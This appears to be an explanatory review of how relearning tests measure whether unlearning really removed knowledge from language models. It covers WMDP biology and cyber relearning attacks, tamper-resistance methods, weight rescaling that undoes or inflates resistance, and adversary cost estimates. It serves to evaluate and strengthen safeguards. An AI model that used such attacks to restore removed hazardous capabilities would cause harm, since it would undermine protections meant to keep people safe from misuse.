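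In one experiment, researchers distilled a model that had never memorised a text into one that had. The second model stopped reciting the text and kept almost all of its other abilities, but a probe still classified its activations with 92.2% accuracy. A probe score is hard to interpret without its own chance level. On one of the researchers' summary scores, which takes the best result over several layers of a model with 70 million weights, probes trained on shuffled labels exceeded 92.9% about one time in 20.

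A probe also measures something narrower than a relearning test does. When Rupa and Andy edited the model's activations to remove the direction the probe reads, the probe's advantage at that layer fell from 0.643 to 0.161, but the model still recited the texts almost as well as before. The probe detects a sign that the model has memorised something, but it doesn't show that anyone could recover the text.

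### Fast relearning without the forgotten facts

Skills that the model was allowed to keep can cause false alarms. Suppose a tester makes a model forget multiplication and compares it with a model that never saw any arithmetic. The unlearned model will probably relearn multiplication sooner because it can still add and carry digits, even if it has lost every multiplication fact. The copying experiment avoided this problem because its never-trained model was trained on addition and subtraction. If the relearning ratio moves towards 1 when the tester switches to a never-trained model with a narrower filter, retained skills may be causing a false alarm.

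To settle the matter, the tester can add a control subject that neither model has studied but that calls on the same skills. For arithmetic, it could be an invented operation, such as a ◇ b = 3a + b. The tester measures how fast both models learn it and calculates

adjusted ratio = relearning ratio on the forgotten subject ÷ ratio on the control subject

Suppose the unlearned model needs 120 steps to relearn multiplication and the never-trained model needs 300, a ratio of 0.4. If the unlearned model learns the invented operation in 150 steps and the never-trained model again needs 300, the control ratio is 0.5. Dividing 0.4 by 0.5 gives an adjusted ratio of 0.8, so most of the apparent residual knowledge was a general head start. This calculation assumes that a head start speeds up both subjects by the same factor, which is only roughly true, so the adjusted ratio is less reliable the further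 the control ratio is from 1.

The control subject also shows when an unlearned model is more capable than the comparison model, because a more capable model will learn the control faster too. Another check is to compare checkpoints matched on general ability, as Shilov and colleagues did.

Fine-tuning can also raise a model's score by making it better at taking the test. One sign of this is a score above the original model's, as Xu and colleagues saw with Yi-6B. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) made Llama-3.1-8B forget part of the WMDP benchmark. Following Deeb and Roger, they fine-tuned it on 80% of the forget set and tested it on the rest. The original model scored 64.0% on the biology questions, while the model unlearned by gradient ascent scored 69.0% after relearning.

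The extra five points may come from practice with questions of this kind, or from luck. The held-out part has only about 29 biology questions, and the reported score is the highest average over any ten passes in a run of 100. Deeb and Roger checked for the effect of practice by giving the original model the same fine-tuning, but Xiao and colleagues do not report that figure. Another check is to test the model on questions in the same format about retained subjects, because practice with the format should raise those scores too.

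The simplest cause of a false alarm is a target that is too easy to learn. Suppose the forgotten knowledge is one memorised sentence, and the unlearned model recites it again after one update while the never-trained model learns it after two. Because a tester can score a model only after a whole update, the resulting ratio of 0.5 is too imprecise to show that unlearning failed. On a continuous learning curve, the unlearned model would have reached the target somewhere between 0 and 1 updates, and the never-trained model somewhere between 1 and 2, so the underlying ratio could be almost anything from 0 to 1.

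A count of one or two steps indicates this problem. The tester should lower the learning rate for both models, or use many sentences instead of one, until the never-trained model takes at least 20 scoring intervals to reach the target.

### Models too damaged to relearn

False reassurances are harder to notice because the developer hopes to see slow relearning. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, applied 12 unlearning methods to four language models and ran the same short relearning test on nearly all of the resulting models. The test was low-rank fine-tuning for five passes over 50 documents from the forget set, at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. The table gives some of their results for Llama-3.1-8B, in percent. Guessing scores 25%. The ATU (align-then-unlearn) method changed this model very little.

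| Method | Forgotten biology, after unlearning | Forgotten biology, after relearning | General questions, after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 69.8 | – | 65.7 |
| ATU | 69.8 | 70.5 | 65.7 |
| NPO | 52.9 | 69.4 | 62.9 |
| RMU | 32.9 | 69.4 | 64.7 |
| Gradient difference | 24.7 | 27.2 | 24.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.7 | 24.7 | 26.8 |

Ranking these methods by how little the model regained would put two failed methods at the top. Gradient ascent would come first, with no recovery at all, but its model had collapsed and was guessing on every subject. ATU would come second, but its model had forgotten nothing and so had nothing to regain. RMU would come last because its unlearning was undone completely, yet it is the only method in the table that removed most of the biology score and left general ability almost intact.

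The same problem appeared in a larger model, Qwen3-32B, which has 32 billion weights. Ten of the eleven methods that Ataee and Triantafillou tested for relearning left its score on the biology questions at or slightly above the original model's. Relearning then changed those ten models' scores on the subjects they were meant to forget by at most a quarter of a percentage point. Judged only by the size of the recovery, all ten methods would look robust.

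A collapsed model may still retain the knowledge it was meant to forget. Gradient ascent and gradient difference both reduced Zephyr, a model with 7 billion weights, to guessing on the forgotten subjects and on general questions. The two models' scores were nearly identical before relearning. After the relearning test, the gradient-ascent model had regained 16.5 points on the forgotten subjects, more than half of what it had lost, while the gradient-difference model had regained 0.3.

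Ataee and Triantafillou detect collapse from inside the model. For each weight, they average the square of the loss gradient over a set of texts, which measures how sensitive the loss is to that weight. They do this before and after unlearning and calculate the relative change:

shift = ‖F − F′‖ / ‖F‖

where F and F′ are the lists of averages for the original and the unlearned model. They calculate the shift separately for forgotten text, for neighbouring subjects that the model should keep, and for general text from Wikipedia. On Llama-3.1-8B, the shift on general text was between 11% and 15% for the three collapsed models that went through the relearning test. It was at most 2.2% for the five models that had forgotten something and then regained it.

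The measure is useful for studying where an unlearning method acts, but a tester who only wants to rule out collapse can ask the model general questions. The collapsed models scored between 24% and 27% on these, and the other five scored above 60%. The internal measurements take two to three hours per model.

General questions can miss damage that is confined to subjects close to the forgotten one. Adaptive-RMU, a variant of RMU, lowered the Llama model's score on general questions by only about four points. But the model then correctly answered only 32 of 100 computer-security questions that it was meant to still be able to answer, while the ATU model answered 82. A relearning test on such a model partly measures how fast it relearns the whole field, so the tester should also record scores on neighbouring subjects.

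To find out whether a damaged model still has the knowledge, the tester can first repair it by fine-tuning it on general text that contains none of the answers. The relearning test starts only once the model's general score is back near the original's. The never-trained model gets the same repair training. If the damaged model's score on the forgotten material rises during the repair and the never-trained model's doesn't, the knowledge was still there. If no amount of repair restores the general score, the relearning test can't support any conclusion about removal.

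The control subject helps here too. If the damaged model needs 600 steps to relearn the forgotten subject and the never-trained model needs 300, the ratio is 2, which looks better than perfect deletion. But if the damaged model also needs 1,200 steps to learn a control subject that the never-trained model learns in 300, the adjusted ratio is 2/4 = 0.5, so the damaged model relearns the forgotten subject faster than its general slowness would predict.

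All these results come from one learning rate and one training budget. Ataee and Triantafillou chose an attack that takes little compute so they could compare methods under identical conditions. A higher rate or a longer run might have restored more in the collapsed models, and they make no claim about any method's absolute robustness.

### Equal starting scores

Smaller differences in starting score also distort the size of the recovery, as they did when Wang and colleagues compared MANU with MMUnlearner. Xiao and colleagues had the same problem when they tested minor component unlearning (MCU), their addition to existing methods. They added it to a method that trains parts of the network to produce outputs unlike the original's, and measured accuracy on WMDP's computer-security questions. Without MCU, accuracy rose 17.0 points during relearning, from 20.2% to 37.2%. With MCU, it rose 5.7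 points, from 25.9% to 31.6%.

About half of MCU's apparent reduction in relearning comes from a difference in starting scores. The gap between the scores before and after relearning is a third as large with MCU, but the model without it started 5.7 points lower and finished only 5.6 points higher.

To remove this effect, Xiao and colleagues saved a copy of each model after every pass of unlearning, stopping both runs at the same loss on general text. They ran the relearning test on every saved copy and compared pairs that had started with almost the same accuracy on the forgotten questions:

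| Questions | Method | Before relearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer security | Without MCU | 23.6 | 38.9 |
| Computer security | With MCU | 23.9 | 32.6 |
| Biology | Without MCU | 23.2 | 29.6 |
| Biology | With MCU | 22.8 | 25.4 |

MCU still comes out ahead. On computer security, its advantage in the gap falls from 11.3 points in the unmatched comparison to 6.6, while its advantage in the final score changes only from 5.6 to 6.3. The final score was the more stable measure, which is a reason to report it even when the starting scores differ.

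The biology result is weak evidence. Xiao and colleagues score a model by the average probability it gives to the right option, which is finer than counting correct answers, but a difference of 4.2 points on about 29 questions still amounts to little more than one question. They give no uncertainty interval. They also have no model that was never trained on the material, so they can compare complete removal only with the 25% expected from guessing.

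A fair comparison needs equal starting accuracy, but the two Zephyr models show that this is not enough. Xiao and colleagues also kept the losses of the paired copies on general text within about a tenth of a percent of each other, which rules out a collapse in only one copy.

Some of the starting scores are suspiciously low. A model that knows nothing should average about 25% on four-option questions. The unlearned model without MCU started at 20.2%, and another variant started at 16.6% on biology. With so few questions, these low scores could be due to chance, but a model that reliably scores below 25% must have some information about the right answer, because otherwise it couldn't avoid it. The tester can check by counting how often the right answer is the option the model rates *least* likely. If that happens clearly more than a quarter of the time, unlearning has reversed the model's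 preference without removing the knowledge.

Rupa and Andy found the same reversal in their probes. After they applied their own unlearning method, some probes got nearly every label wrong, so an auditor looking only at accuracy would have concluded that the trace was gone. They recommend reporting the larger of accuracy and one minus accuracy.

### Probabilities pushed far down

When relearning speed is measured as the time to reach a target loss, an unlearning method can increase that time by making the forgotten text extremely improbable. Suppose unlearning lowers the probability of *Le Petit Sultan* as the title of Al-Kuwaiti's book to 10⁻³⁰ and that of every other invented title to 10⁻⁴⁰. The model will never output the right title, but it still assigns that title ten billion times the probability of any alternative. Fine-tuning has to reverse the drop in probability before the loss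 returns to normal, and the number of steps this takes has little to do with how much information about Al-Kuwaiti remains in the model.

Ataee and Triantafillou's results include a real case of this kind. In the table above, the Llama-3.1-8B model unlearned with NPO still answered 52.9% of the biology questions correctly, while the one unlearned with RMU answered only 32.9%. Yet NPO had caused far more forgetting as measured by perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per token. NPO multiplied the perplexity of the forgotten text by about 10³¹, which adds about 71 to the loss, and RMU multiplied it by about 10⁴, which adds about 9.

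Rupa and Andy also found that a model's loss can change while its knowledge remains. Four published unlearning methods changed a small model's outputs by up to 62 nats, a factor of about 10²⁷ in probability, but the researchers could still distinguish memorised text from controls with a probe.

A starting loss higher than uniform guessing gives is a sign that relearning speed is misleading. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, uniform guessing gives a loss of ln(50,257), or about 10.8. A model that was never trained on the forgotten text but can write ordinary sentences should have a lower loss than that on almost any text. A loss far above 10.8 therefore means that unlearning has pushed down the probabilities of the correct tokens, and how far the loss must fall during relearning doesn't measure how much knowledge was removed.

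Shilov and colleagues' logit bias corrects only the part of this that is the same in every context. A more direct check is to use a target that depends on the order of the answers, such as accuracy on multiple-choice questions or how often the model ranks the true title above a list of false ones. If a model reaches the loss target slowly but the ranking target quickly, the slowness comes from the probabilities it assigns.

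### Changes that are slow to undo

An unlearning method can also slow relearning by changing the weights in ways that gradient descent takes a long time to reverse. To explain how this happens, Xiao and colleagues record the model's activations on the forgotten text and find the directions in which they vary most. A few directions account for most of the variation, and the activations vary only slightly along the many others. Existing methods mainly change the activations along those few directions, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of those changes.

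Their theory gives the share of the change along direction k that relearning undoes in T steps:

share undone ≈ 1 − exp(−c × σ²ₖ × T)

where σ²ₖ is the variance of the activations in that direction and c is a constant. Suppose c × σ²ₖ is 0.1 for a dominant direction and 0.001 for a minor one. After 50 steps, relearning has undone 99% of the change in the first and 5% of the change in the second. Undoing 95% of the change in the minor direction takes about 3,000 steps. MCU removes the dominant directions from the activations before it calculates the unlearning loss, so that the change falls mostly on the minor ones.

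Neither a slow reversal nor a higher condition number, which Tran's method aims for, shows that the change removed any information. A tester who runs only 50 steps would see the same flat curve whether the knowledge was gone or was still there but hidden by a change that takes 3,000 steps to reverse.

Xiao and colleagues argue that more steps would not help much. They say the minor directions carry details specific to individual examples, so the gradients from other examples cancel out and fine-tuning on related facts can never rebuild those directions. If they are right, the obstacle is real for an adversary who has only related data. Their derivation treats the network as linear in its weights near the starting point, which they acknowledge is an approximation. They also tested the design directly on the computer-security questions, where removing the 32 dominant directions gave 31.6% after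 relearning, compared with 36.9% for 32 directions from further down the list and 37.6% for 32 random ones.

The overall scale of the weights can have a similar effect. The WMDP experiments in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* used a pretrained model with 2 billion weights and set α to 0.25 and β to 0, which multiplies every weight by 0.75 before distillation. This removes no information, because dividing by 0.75 restores the weights exactly. The repaired models relearned more slowly, which must be due to either the distillation that followed or the changed scale. They also scored 4.88% lower on MMLU, which the researchers attribute to too little distillation. The WMDP experiments had no never-trained model for comparison, so they can't show how much of the slowdown came from removal rather than damage or poor scaling.

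Signs of this kind of obstacle include a curve that is still climbing when the budget runs out, a result that changes greatly with the learning rate or optimiser, and enormous gradients in the first few steps, which Qi and colleagues found with TAR. The tester should rerun the sweep with a second optimiser and extend the best run to several times the original budget. If the model then recovers all at once, the earlier slowness was due to an obstacle to training. The control subject is useful here too, because badly scaled weights should also slow the learning of new facts.

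### Methods tuned to the test

Developers who use relearning tests to improve their methods will gradually fit the methods to the tests. The mildest form of this is choosing a setting by its relearning score. Xiao and colleagues tried seven values for the number of dominant directions MCU should remove and chose one by the accuracy after relearning, the same measure they report.

Picking the lowest of several noisy scores makes a method look better than it is, just as picking the highest score in a sweep makes an adversary look stronger. The effect is probably small here. On biology, accuracy after relearning was between 24.2% and 26.4% for every published setting from 4 to 32 directions, and the setting they used gave the highest of these. With only 2 directions it was 36.7%, worse than the 29.7% without MCU. A developer whose method is more sensitive to its settings could easily report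 a lucky setting as a typical one. Choosing the settings on one set of forgotten facts and reporting the result on another guards against this.

Fitting a method to one *kind* of attack is a more serious problem. A method may resist the fine-tuning its developers used but fail against a slightly different version, as TAR did when Qi and colleagues changed the learning-rate schedule. The tester needs an attack the developers didn't use, preferably one that exploits how the method works.

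Xiao and colleagues tried an attack of this sort on their own method. MCU changes the model's activations, so the attacker fine-tunes the unlearned model to restore the original model's activations on the available questions. On computer security, the attack raised the score of a model unlearned by gradient ascent from 25.2% to 58.6%, slightly above the original's 57.6%. It raised the score of the model with MCU only from 25.8% to 28.7%.

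They describe this as a strictly stronger threat than ordinary fine-tuning because the attacker also has the original model, but it recovered less than ordinary fine-tuning, which had brought the MCU model to 31.6% on the same questions. On biology it recovered slightly more, 28.0% against 26.4%. The fair summary for each subject is the higher of the two scores, though neither score predicts how much a third attack would recover. The new attack is also useful only to testers, because an adversary who already had the original model wouldn't need to attack the unlearned one.

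Some methods, such as TAR and Tran's, train the model to resist relearning. A good score on the same kind of relearning test is then almost guaranteed, so it is weak evidence of removal. The best protection is for someone other than the developer to choose the final attacks, including the data, optimiser and budget, after the developer has finished changing the weights.

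## Whether the never-trained curve is the right standard

People who run relearning tests disagree about whether the goal should be a relearning ratio of 1, an exact match with the never-trained model. Some accept any ratio of 1 or more, some want it as close to 1 as possible, and some want it as high as possible. Others don't compare against the never-trained model and care only about how much data and computation an adversary would need.

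The choice of standard can reverse the verdict on a method. Mandal and Gottwald made one image generator forget the handwritten digit 1 and another forget male faces. They fine-tuned each on 20 forgotten pictures for 50 steps, had it generate 128 pictures, and used a classifier to find the share that showed the forgotten class. They then divided the change in that share by the change for a generator trained only on the retain set:

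normalised change = |share after relearning − share before| ÷ the same change for the never-trained generator

| Unlearning method | Digits | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 | – |
| Ascent and descent in turn | 0.315 | – |
| Earlier feature-unlearning method | 0.261 | 1.443 |
| Gradient surgery | 0.288 | 1.329 |
| UNO | 0.270 | 1.357 |
| UNO-S | 0.288 | 1.529 |

Gradient surgery removes the part of each retain-set update that would also help on the forget set. UNO (unlearning via orthogonalization) adds a penalty that pushes the two sets' gradients towards right angles, and UNO-S alternates between gradient surgery and UNO. The first two methods have no entry for faces because they left the generator producing white images.

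If every share comes from 128 pictures, the published ratios fit whole numbers of pictures only if the never-trained generator produced 111 more 1s and 70 more male faces after relearning. On that assumption, the unlearned generators, excluding gradient ascent, produced 29 to 35 more 1s and 93 to 107 more male faces. The smallest gap on faces between an unlearned generator and the never-trained one, 23 pictures, is about three times the sampling error. But each figure comes from a single relearning run, so differences between runs could matter more than sampling error. The zero for gradient ascent is not evidence of forgetting, because that generator no longer drew recognisable digits. Its Fréchet Inception Distance, a measure of how far generated pictures are from real ones, was 612, against 21 for the original.

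On faces, the unlearned generators relearned more than the never-trained one, which counts against them under any comparison with that model. People would disagree about the digit results. Mandal and Gottwald take the slow relearning as a sign that the generator really forgot the digit. Someone who wants the two models to behave alike would reject the result, since the unlearned generators regained only about a quarter to a third as much as the never-trained one. Someone worried about an adversary would notice that 20 pictures were enough to make the never-trained generator produce mostly 1s.

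### No faster than a never-trained model

Siddiqui and colleagues require that, after the same fine-tuning, the unlearned model score no higher on the held-out forgotten examples than the never-trained model. They also require that unlearning preserve accuracy on ordinary test data. They reason that an attacker who has some of the forgotten examples can always teach them to a model afresh, whatever the unlearning method, so the method is at fault only for recovery beyond what fresh learning would produce.

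The never-trained curve suits a forget set that can be listed, such as Al-Kuwaiti's biography. It is a much less clear standard for a topic, because the conclusion depends on the filter, as it did for Rathi and Radford's RMU model.

A deeper objection is that a model can meet the standard and still contain the deleted fact. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, construct a case in which the whole model is one number, θ, which starts at 0. One training example has the label +1 or −1, with equal chances, and all the others have the label 0. Each training step moves θ a fraction η of the way towards the current label. If n steps follow the special example, the model ends at

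θ = label × η(1 − η)ⁿ

With η = 0.1 and n = 50, θ is about +0.0005 or −0.0005. Suppose a tester fine-tunes on the special example at the same rate until the loss, ½(θ − label)², falls below 0.01. This takes 19 steps, the same as for a model that never saw the example and starts from exactly 0. The relearning ratio is therefore 1, even though the tester could read the label from the sign of θ.

In a real network nobody knows which number to look at, so a trace of this kind may be impossible to read in practice. But matching the never-trained curve only rules out traces that speed up fine-tuning, and a person with a legal right to deletion may care about other traces too.

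### The same speed in both directions

A stricter standard requires the unlearned model to relearn neither faster nor slower than the never-trained one. Chundawat and colleagues take this view, treating an Anamnesis Index far above 1 as a warning. They worry that clumsy deletion draws attention to the deleted data, which unlearning researchers call the Streisand effect.

Suppose a model learns the biography of any newly invented author in about 300 steps but needs 1,500 for Al-Kuwaiti. An outsider who can fine-tune the model could reasonably conclude that someone had removed his biography. For a real person, the deletion itself may be sensitive, for instance if the training data came from a clinic's records.

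*Reminiscence Attack on Residuals* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025), a paper on privacy attacks, shows that outsiders can use learning speed in this way, at least when the speed is too high. It tested whether an outsider could tell that an image classifier had learned a class and then unlearned it. The outsider has no never-trained model, so they compare the suspected class with classes the classifier never saw. Classifiers relearned unlearned classes faster than they learned new ones, even when their outputs resembled those of a retrained model. The attack identified unlearned classes with up to 90% accuracy, and its accuracy was up to 1.9 times that of earlier attacks based on outputs. For single images, it was at most 1.12 times that of earlier attacks.

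They also propose an unlearning method that reduces the leak. It first trains the network so that its internal features for the deleted data are unrelated to the original ones, then fine-tunes on the retain set until the model converges. This brought the attack close to random guessing and took 2–12% of the computation of full retraining.

Xiao, Ye and colleagues did not test whether slow relearning leaks information in the same way, but this work suggests that it does. Their score for a class rises as the model learns it faster, so a class that the model learned abnormally slowly would look as though it had never been in the training data. An outsider who flagged unusually slow as well as unusually fast learning would catch it. This inference is strongest when the outsider can find comparison classes or facts of about the same difficulty, because otherwise slow learning might only mean that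 the material is hard.

Showing that a model meets the two-sided standard takes more work, because it requires an equivalence test with several runs of the unlearned and never-trained models. Relearning speed is also only one of the measurements an outsider could compare. In Ataee and Triantafillou's tests, NPO raised the perplexity of the forgotten text so much that anyone who could read the model's probabilities would see, without fine-tuning it, that the model had been altered.

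When a developer removes a dangerous subject from a model, keeping the removal secret has little value because the developer will usually announce it. Nobody is harmed if an outsider finds out that a published model was trained to forget virology, and the developer gains nothing by making virology as easy to teach to that model as to one never trained on it.

### As slow as possible

Developers who fear misuse therefore often aim for the slowest relearning they can get. Tamper-resistance training such as TAR has this aim, and Tran designs an unlearning method to maximise relearning convergence delay. But Tran also describes the goal of unlearning as a model that performs like one retrained without the forget set. The two goals agree while the unlearned model relearns faster than the retrained one. Once it relearns as slowly, they conflict, because any further delay makes it less like the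 retrained model.

A ratio above 1 needs an explanation, because the never-trained model has no forget-set knowledge to remove. The unlearned model may know even less than the never-trained one, which may have picked up some knowledge of the topic from related text. Or the unlearned model's weights may be arranged in a way that makes fine-tuning slow. This would hinder an adversary as much as missing knowledge does, but only until someone finds a training set-up that avoids the problem.

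Rosati and colleagues show that models with the same knowledge can learn at very different speeds. For example, if a model's output is a × b × x, where a and b are weights, the settings a = b = 1 and a = 10, b = 0.1 give the same output for every x. But the gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight, so a small step of gradient descent changes the product ab by an amount proportional to a² + b². That is 2 for the first setting and about 100 for the second, so at the same learning rate the second model learns about 50 times faster.

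In this tiny model, a tester could cancel the difference by changing the learning rate. In a large network, the same trick can apply to only some layers, and then no single learning rate cancels the difference. Sweeping over learning rates only partly solves the problem.

A second construction removes the knowledge completely. Let x be +1 or −1 and let the right answer be x itself. With a = 0 the model outputs 0 for every input, so its output contains no information about the answer. If b = 1, one step of gradient descent with a step size of 1 sets a to 1, and the model is perfect. If b = 0, both gradients are zero and the model never learns anything. So two models with exactly the same outputs and no knowledge of the answer can learn it at completely different speeds. The model with b = 0 isn't safe either, since a small random change to its weights would let it learn.

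From such cases, Rosati and colleagues prove a general limit. If someone computes a guarantee of slow relearning only from the information in a model, and rescaling doesn't change the measure of that information, then the guaranteed relearning time can be no longer than that of the rescaled version that relearns fastest. They claim that removing information doesn't by itself guarantee slow relearning, but they stress that unlearning and filtering can still be useful.

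They also ran a test on BERT-Tiny, a very small language model. They trained it on a task until it reached 91.7% accuracy, then scrubbed the task from its weights and counted the steps it took to recover:

| Model | Steps to recover |
|---|---|
| Scrubbed, average of three seeds | 252 |
| Never trained on the task, average of three seeds | 75 |
| Scrubbed, one seed, as released | 280 |
| The same scrubbed model, rescaled | 25 |
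| Random weights | more than 1,000 |

Based on the averages, the scrubbed model has a relearning ratio of about 3.4, and a developer who wants slow relearning would call that a great success. Rescaling one copy without changing its outputs lowered its ratio to about 0.33. That lower figure isn't a fair measure of the scrubbing either, because the table has no rescaled version of the never-trained model, which might also have learned faster. The never-trained model was also worse at the tasks that both models were supposed to keep. A fair test would search over the same rescalings for both models and compare the fastest version of each, as it does for learning rates.

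Other attempts to do better than the never-trained model have had mixed results. Siddiqui and colleagues applied TAR to image classifiers that had already been treated with SCRUB, circuit breakers or weight distortion, and it added no resistance in any case. The most promising results come from Glarou and Jaggi, whose largest model needed 20 times as many medical tokens as one trained only on filtered text, even with the learning rate tuned for each model.

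Some of their results suggest that at least part of the gap comes from an obstacle to learning. When they delayed the suppression until 60% of the way through pretraining, the 521-million-weight model needed 16 times as many tokens as the filtered one, against 13.5 times when suppression ran from the start. The late-start model was harder to teach even though it had spent longer learning from ordinary text without interference, and so had more chance to pick up stray medical knowledge. Another explanation is that the later suppression had less time to wear off. On medical exam questions, the suppressed models also lost their lead over the token-filtered ones by the end of a longer fine-tuning run. Glarou and Jaggi leave open whether their models hold less medical knowledge or organise it differently.

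A developer can reasonably treat a ratio above 1 as a useful extra if other people have tried to get around it. When the goal is deletion, a ratio above 1 adds no value and may expose the person who requested the deletion.

### A fixed cost

The three standards so far all depend on the never-trained model, so none of them helps if that model is itself easy to teach. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, the never-trained model reached about 50% on multiplication and division within 500 steps of fine-tuning, or about 2 million tokens, when the researchers took the best learning rate at each point. An unlearned model that matched it would still have regained about half of the forbidden ability.

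The alternative is to measure how many examples or tokens, or how much money, relearning takes, and ask whether that is enough to deter the adversaries in question. The largest test of how long never-trained models resist learning the missing material is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). They pretrained language models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, after removing documents that contained two or more terms from a list related to biological threats. The strictest version removed 8.4% of the main pretraining documents. They tested the models on WMDP questions, after dropping those that other models could answer from the options alone. This was necessary because always choosing the longest option scored 46% on the original questions.

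They then fine-tuned the models on specialised biology text for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, training all the weights in two runs and using low-rank fine-tuning in two others. They report that the filtered models resisted this attack more than ten times longer than models protected by methods applied after pretraining. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't raise the filtered models' scores on the biology questions, but it quickly undid circuit breakers.

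O'Brien and colleagues then ask whether this is enough, and answer cautiously. Someone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning almost certainly has the hardware, code and skill to run thousands more. Their own runs took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, which would cost about $100 at $3 per chip-hour. They suspect that good data will be the bottleneck instead. Making the WMDP data sets and questions cost over $200,000, and they estimate that an adversary's data could cost tens of thousands of dollars and need expert help. They add that nobody understands well how the effort spent on such data relates to how well fine-tuning on it works.

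If they are right, steps are the wrong unit for this purpose, and testers should vary the number and quality of distinct documents. Monetary cost is also an unstable measure, because computation gets cheaper and, once someone publishes a good data set, the next adversary gets it for free.

The amount of retraining needed also depends heavily on the target. Glarou and Jaggi's largest filtered model reached the unfiltered model's loss on medical papers after only 0.10 million tokens, about 3,000 times fewer than O'Brien and colleagues' models withstood. The studies differ in model size, subject and filter, but much of the gap probably comes from what they measured. A model can get better at predicting medical prose by learning its vocabulary and style from a small sample, but it needs specific facts to answer specific questions. Even the 2.09 million tokens that Glarou and Jaggi's suppressed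 model needed were only 0.01% of its pretraining data. At roughly six operations per weight per token, training on them takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁶ operations, which one modern chip could do in under a minute. An attack can therefore take very little compute even when the ratio is 20.

Rosati and colleagues dispute the *Deep Ignorance* result itself. They fine-tuned two of the released models on the WMDP biology questions for 293 steps of plain gradient descent, with and without a cheap rescaling that left the models' outputs unchanged. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs:

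| Model | Questions used in fine-tuning | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9 | 60.0 |
| Filtered | 58.5 | 45.3 |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3 | 54.0 |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 61.5 | 42.7 |

They conclude that the filtered model's resistance comes from how its weights happen to be scaled, and that filtering may do little once a tester allows for this. Their results show that the ranking of the two models can change, but that conclusion goes too far. The rescaled filtered model caught up on the questions it had trained on, which it could have memorised. On held-out questions it was still six points behind, compared with about 15 before rescaling. The standard deviation was around five points over three runs, so it's unclear whether the remaining gap is real. They also compared a sped-up filtered model with an unfiltered model at its ordinary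 speed, although under their own theory they should have compared the fastest version of each. Their runs were about a thirtieth as long as O'Brien and colleagues' and used a different kind of test. O'Brien and colleagues' figure is best read as the effort needed for the attacks they tried, and they say that such tests can't establish the worst case.

An adversary can also supply missing knowledge without fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues gave their models a passage containing the answer along with each question, and the filtered models answered well. Circuit breakers prevented this, but no defence they tested withstood fine-tuning combined with such passages. If a search engine can supply the missing facts, the effort needed to relearn them overstates the protection.

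When the aim is to remove a tendency, such as writing toxic text, filtering the training data may not make a model any slower to teach. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had trained on data filtered for harmful content, and these were not consistently harder to fine-tune than unfiltered ones. They suspect that a model needs precise facts to answer scientific questions but can learn to be toxic without them. For tendencies of this kind, an unlearned model could match a never-trained one and still relearn quickly.

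### Deletion requests and dangerous abilities

For a deletion request, the unlearned model should at least relearn the data no faster than models retrained without it. If outsiders can fine-tune the model and the deletion is private, it should also relearn no slower. The dollar cost of relearning is irrelevant here, and a ratio of 3 should not count in the developer's favor.

For a dangerous ability, the developer first has to consider what relearning would cost an adversary. It should name the level of ability that would be harmful, the resources of the people it is worried about, and the cheapest attack testers have found, including the cost of the data. Comparing the unlearned model with a never-trained one then shows how much of the remaining risk better unlearning could remove. If the unlearned model relearns the ability as fast as the never-trained model learns it, and the cost is still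 too low, leaving the topic out of the training data would not have been enough either, and the developer needs other safeguards or should not publish the weights.

The same pair of curves can show a good result for data deletion and a bad one for preventing misuse, or the reverse. If an unlearned model needs 30,000 expert-written documents to regain a subject and a never-trained model needs 50,000, the ratio is 0.6. That ratio, if reliable, means the deletion failed, but a developer might accept it for a dangerous subject if no likely adversary could assemble 30,000 such documents. If both models needed 200 web pages, the ratio would be 1, which is a good result for deletion, but the unlearning would not protect against someone who wanted to restore the ability.
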